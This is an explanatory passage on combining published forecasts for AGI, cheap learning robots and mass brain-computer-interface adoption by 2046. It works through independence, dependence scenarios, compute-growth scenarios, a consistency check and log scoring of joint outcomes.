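Most published forecasts cover one technology at a time, so our forecaster has to assemble a joint forecast herself. Her sources surveyed different people at different times and defined their milestones differently, so the result illustrates the method but is not a reliable prediction.

### The published forecasts

For AI, she can use the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, the public, and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. As noted earlier, its AGI question excludes physical work, and its dates are conditional on most panelists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. In April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters both gave that condition a median probability of 80%. The median year was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050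 among experts.

The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000.

BCI forecasts are harder to choose between. Metaculus' *When will Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI) reach smartphone-level market penetration?* (2024) is about mass adoption, but only five people had answered it by August 2025. The Metaculus question about permission to sell Neuralink's implant to general consumers had 86 forecasters in the version listed beside Jgalt's question on Neuralink's first human implant. On Manifold, where users bet with play money, a related market listed with *What Percent of The BCI Market Will Neuralink have in 2040?* concerns 100,000 Americans having implants.

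| Milestone | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | LEAP's median expert | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| General-purpose robot that learns from video, under $20,000 | 112 on Metaculus | 74% before 2030 |
| BCIs as widespread as smartphones | 5 on Metaculus | 25% by January 2046, 50% by April 2066, 75% by 2094 |
| US permission to sell Neuralink's implant to general consumers | 86 on Metaculus | 25% by August 2029, 50% by February 2034, 75% by January 2042 |
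| At least 100,000 people in the US with implanted BCIs | Manifold's users | 52% by 2040 |

### AI and BCIs by 2046

The five-person question gives a 25% chance of mass BCI adoption by January 2046, so 2046 is a convenient deadline. LEAP's experts did not give a probability for that year, but our forecaster can interpolate between the end of 2039 and the end of 2050. The end of 2046 is seven elevenths of the way through that period, so if the probability rises steadily, it reaches about 41% by then. That figure is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so the marginal probability is 0.8 × 0.41, or about 33%.

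She assumes the steady rise, since the experts' answers show only that the conditional probability is between 25% and 50%, which puts the marginal probability between 20% and 40%. The deadlines also differ by most of a year, but using the start of 2046 would lower the AI figure only to about 31%.

If the two milestones are independent, the chance of both is 0.33 × 0.25, or about 8%. The Fréchet bounds are 0 and 25%.

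The BCI figure is the weakest part of this calculation. It comes from only five forecasters, so one new answer could move the median by years, and the middle half of the distribution already covers almost 50 years. She would like to replace the figure with one from the question that has 86 forecasters, but that question is about a much easier milestone, regulatory approval for Neuralink to sell its implant to healthy people. That could happen decades before most people want one, if they ever do.

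She can still use it to see how much the choice of milestone matters. Permission has at least a 75% chance by 2046, according to the 86 forecasters. With AI at 33%, the chance of both is about 25% under independence, and the bounds are 8% and 33%. Replacing adoption with permission triples the joint probability, even if her view of how AI and BCIs are linked stays the same.

The larger crowd may also be wrong, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd was far more pessimistic about approval for able-bodied people. Manifold's milestone falls between approval and mass adoption, but 100,000 people is only about 0.03% of the US population, and most of them could be patients. None of these better-known questions can replace a well-supported forecast of mass adoption, so the rest of the calculation still uses the 25%.

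### Adding robots

The robot forecast has an earlier deadline. A robot that goes on sale before 2030 also meets the 2046 deadline, so the 2046 probability must be at least 74%. Suppose our forecaster gives the robot a 60% chance of arriving in the following 16 years if it misses the first deadline. Its probability by 2046 is then 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.6, or about 90%.

Under independence, the chance of all three milestones is 0.33 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 7.4%. Including the robot milestone barely lowers the result, because the forecast chance of a cheap robot that can learn from video by 2046 is 90%.

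The milestone is not very demanding. The question's title includes a price and a way of learning but no minimum success rate, and Metaculus users point out that many robots already cost less than $20,000. A robot could meet the milestone and still be too slow or unreliable for most homes.

Specialists are more cautious about ordinary use. 24 Канал's *Опитування SoftServe показало, коли роботи стануть частиною повсякденного життя* (2026) reports that 85% of 61 surveyed specialists at the technology company SoftServe said robots would need at least 5 to 10 years to become part of everyday life. Since "at least" sets no latest date, this result fits almost any probability for 2046. Professional forecasters quoted in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* say humanoids are still experimental, and one notes that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a lot of robots. If our forecaster requires robots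 to be common in homes and gives that a 50% chance, the chance of all three falls from 7.4% to 4.1%.

She could avoid combining forecasts from different crowds by finding one panel that had forecast AI and robots together. LEAP has come close. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) shows that its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 each describe what both software and robots can do. But no scenario fits a panelist who expects rapid progress in software and slow progress in robots, so the scenarios assume much of the dependence that a joint forecast is supposed to estimate.

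LEAP also asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which is not the same as the probability that the scenario happens. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks that 90% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it happened and 5% if it didn't. Her median forecast for the share choosing it is 5%, well below the 30% chance she gives rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably misread the question and recommends asking for the probability directly. LEAP's team corrected the wording in its report but maintained that the problem did not affect the main findings.

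The AGI question is clearer because it calls for a probability. But the event is still panelists agreeing that AGI has arrived, which might happen a few years after its actual arrival.

### Low, moderate and high dependence

Our forecaster can now replace the independence assumption with conditional probabilities. In this table, she keeps the three marginal probabilities at 33%, 90% and 25%, and assumes that once she knows whether AI has arrived, also knowing whether robots have arrived would not change her probability for BCIs.

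| Dependence | BCIs if AI arrives | Robots if AI arrives | AI and BCIs | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 90% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Low | 30% | 93% | 9.9% | 9.2% |
| Moderate | 40% | 96% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| High | 60% | 99% | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| Upper bound | 76% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The link between AI and BCIs accounts for nearly all of the increase in the joint probability that correlation could produce. The probability for robots can rise only from 90% to 100%, so even a perfect link between AI and robots would raise the joint probability by at most a ninth.

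Low dependence fits the evidence on implants best, because AI has done much more for decoders than for electrodes or clinical trials. The earlier example with a decoder and "everything else" gave a dependence ratio of 1.125, which would mean a 9.3% joint probability for the AI and BCI milestones. Moderate dependence is also possible, because that example had a deadline of 2040. By 2046, AI would have had six more years to help with electrodes and trials, and smartphone-level adoption might come through headsets, whose decoders seem to benefit more from scale.

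High dependence between AGI and mass adoption of BCIs is hard to defend. For the marginal probability of mass adoption to stay at 25%, the probability would have to be 60% with AGI and only about 8% without it. A forecaster would have to believe that mass adoption was very unlikely unless AI first matched professionals at nearly all mental work.

### Building the forecast from compute scenarios

Our forecaster could start with growth in computing power instead of choosing conditional probabilities directly. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 36 in 2024. The International Energy Agency's projections for 2030 range from 62 to 108 gigawatts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives both sets of figures.

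She can use these as three scenarios, in which capacity grows about 1.7-fold, 2.6-fold or 3-fold over six years. The probabilities in this table are her own guesses, chosen so that the averages match the published or interpolated figures.

| | Slow growth | Middle | Fast growth | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 25% | 50% | 25% | |
| AI | 16% | 32% | 52% | 33% |
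| Robots | 82% | 91% | 96% | 90% |
| BCIs | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| All three | 2.6% | 7.3% | 15.0% | 8.0% |

The AI milestone is more than three times as likely if compute grows fast as if it grows slowly. But the joint probability is only 8.0%, compared with 7.4% under independence, because the BCI milestone barely depends on compute.

Assuming that BCIs depend more strongly on growth doesn't change the answer much. If their probability ran from 5% with slow growth to 45% with fast growth, the joint probability would be only 9.4%. Reaching the 12.7% for moderate dependence would require wider scenarios or some other link, such as AI directly helping engineers build better implants. The table leaves out that kind of help because it multiplies the three probabilities within each scenario.

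Gigawatts are also a crude measure of compute, because newer chips do more work with the same power and large data centres do much besides AI. A forecaster might do better to define the scenarios by AI progress itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) gives several AI models' forecasts of how the risk of various catastrophes would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. Researchers could ask the models the same question about robots and BCIs, then combine the answers with a probability for each pace of progress.

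### Is 33% too low for AI?

LEAP's forecasters have often underestimated AI. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. AI did solve one.

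These two cases fit a wider pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Experts came closer but also underestimated it.

Moving the AGI date forward by the same amount would be a mistake, because LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and progress on programming and mathematics may be weak evidence of progress on the hardest ones. But the 33% probability for AGI could easily be too low. If our forecaster raises it to 60% and leaves the other probabilities alone, the chance of all three under independence rises from 7.4% to 13.5%. That increase is slightly larger than the one from replacing independence with moderate dependence.

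Dependence would then matter less. If the AI milestone has a 33% chance, perfect dependence between the AI and BCI milestones triples the chance of reaching both, from 8.3% to 25%. If the AI milestone has a 60% chance, perfect dependence raises the chance of both only from 15% to 25%.

### A check with the law of total probability

Before she trusts any of these numbers, our forecaster should check that they fit together. By the law of total probability,

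P(BCIs) = P(AI) × P(BCIs given AI) + P(no AI) × P(BCIs given no AI)

Suppose she decides that BCIs have a 40% chance with AI and uses the published 25% as their chance without it. The formula then gives an overall chance of 0.33 × 0.4 + 0.67 × 0.25, or about 30%, which contradicts the published figure because the 25% already averages over futures with and without AI. To keep the overall chance at 25%, she has to lower the chance of BCIs without AI to (0.25 − 0.132)/0.67, or about 18%.

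The same check shows why she can't always change one marginal probability alone. Suppose she accepts moderate dependence, with BCIs at 40% if AI arrives and 18% if it doesn't, and then raises AI from 33% to 60%. The probability of BCIs should rise to about 31%, and the probability of both to 24%. Keeping BCIs at 25% makes sense only if she thinks the five Metaculus forecasters had already assumed a high probability of AI, or if she also changes the conditional probabilities.

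Passing the check doesn't make a forecast accurate. Independence passes it too, as does every other row of the dependence table.

### How to score a joint forecast

By the end of 2046, the world will have reached both the AI and BCI milestones, only the AI milestone, only the BCI milestone, or neither. A joint forecast gives each of these four outcomes a probability. Alexander likewise describes a conditional forecast as an implicit judgement about four combinations. A simple score for a joint forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that happened. The score is zero if the forecaster gave that outcome 100%, and more negative the less likely she thought it was.

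Two forecasters can agree on both marginal probabilities and still get different scores, as this comparison shows.

| Outcome by 2046 | Independence | Moderate dependence | Advantage of moderate dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8% | 13% | +0.47 |
| AI only | 25% | 20% | −0.22 |
| BCIs only | 17% | 12% | −0.35 |
| Neither | 50% | 55% | +0.09 |

If a platform scored AI and BCIs separately, the two forecasters would get the same score whatever happened. Scoring only whether both milestones arrived would be better, but it would count "AI only" and "neither" as the same result, even though they support opposite views of how the two technologies are linked. With three technologies, there are eight outcomes to score.

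A single result would again be weak evidence. Even if moderate dependence were correct, its average advantage would be only about 0.03 per pair, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favor would take more than a hundred pairs.

Forecasters can also score joint forecasts of dates. They could divide future dates into five-year periods and give a probability to every combination, such as AI in 2036–2040 and BCIs in 2041–2045. Scoring these probabilities would reward someone who correctly predicted the gap between the two. A median date gives much less information. Metaculus's community date for Neuralink's first human implant was 22 August 2024, and the operation took place on 28 January that year. The forecast was about seven months late, but we can't tell whether a January operation should have been a surprise without the rest of the distribution.

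Nearer milestones would give faster feedback. For example, a platform could pair the $20,000 robot with an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. LEAP's median expert expected such an AI by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. But by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% time horizon of just over three hours, already close to the experts' 3.4-hour forecast for the end of the year. If the AI milestone becomes almost certain, forecasters will learn little about dependence from the pair, so a platform should choose milestones that are still uncertain.

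Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game that gives results without the wait for real events. The researchers can replay the game many times from the same saved position, so they could count how often two events both happen and compare that frequency with a forecaster's joint probability. Such a test is needed because AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones about a year ago. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI forecasters were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.
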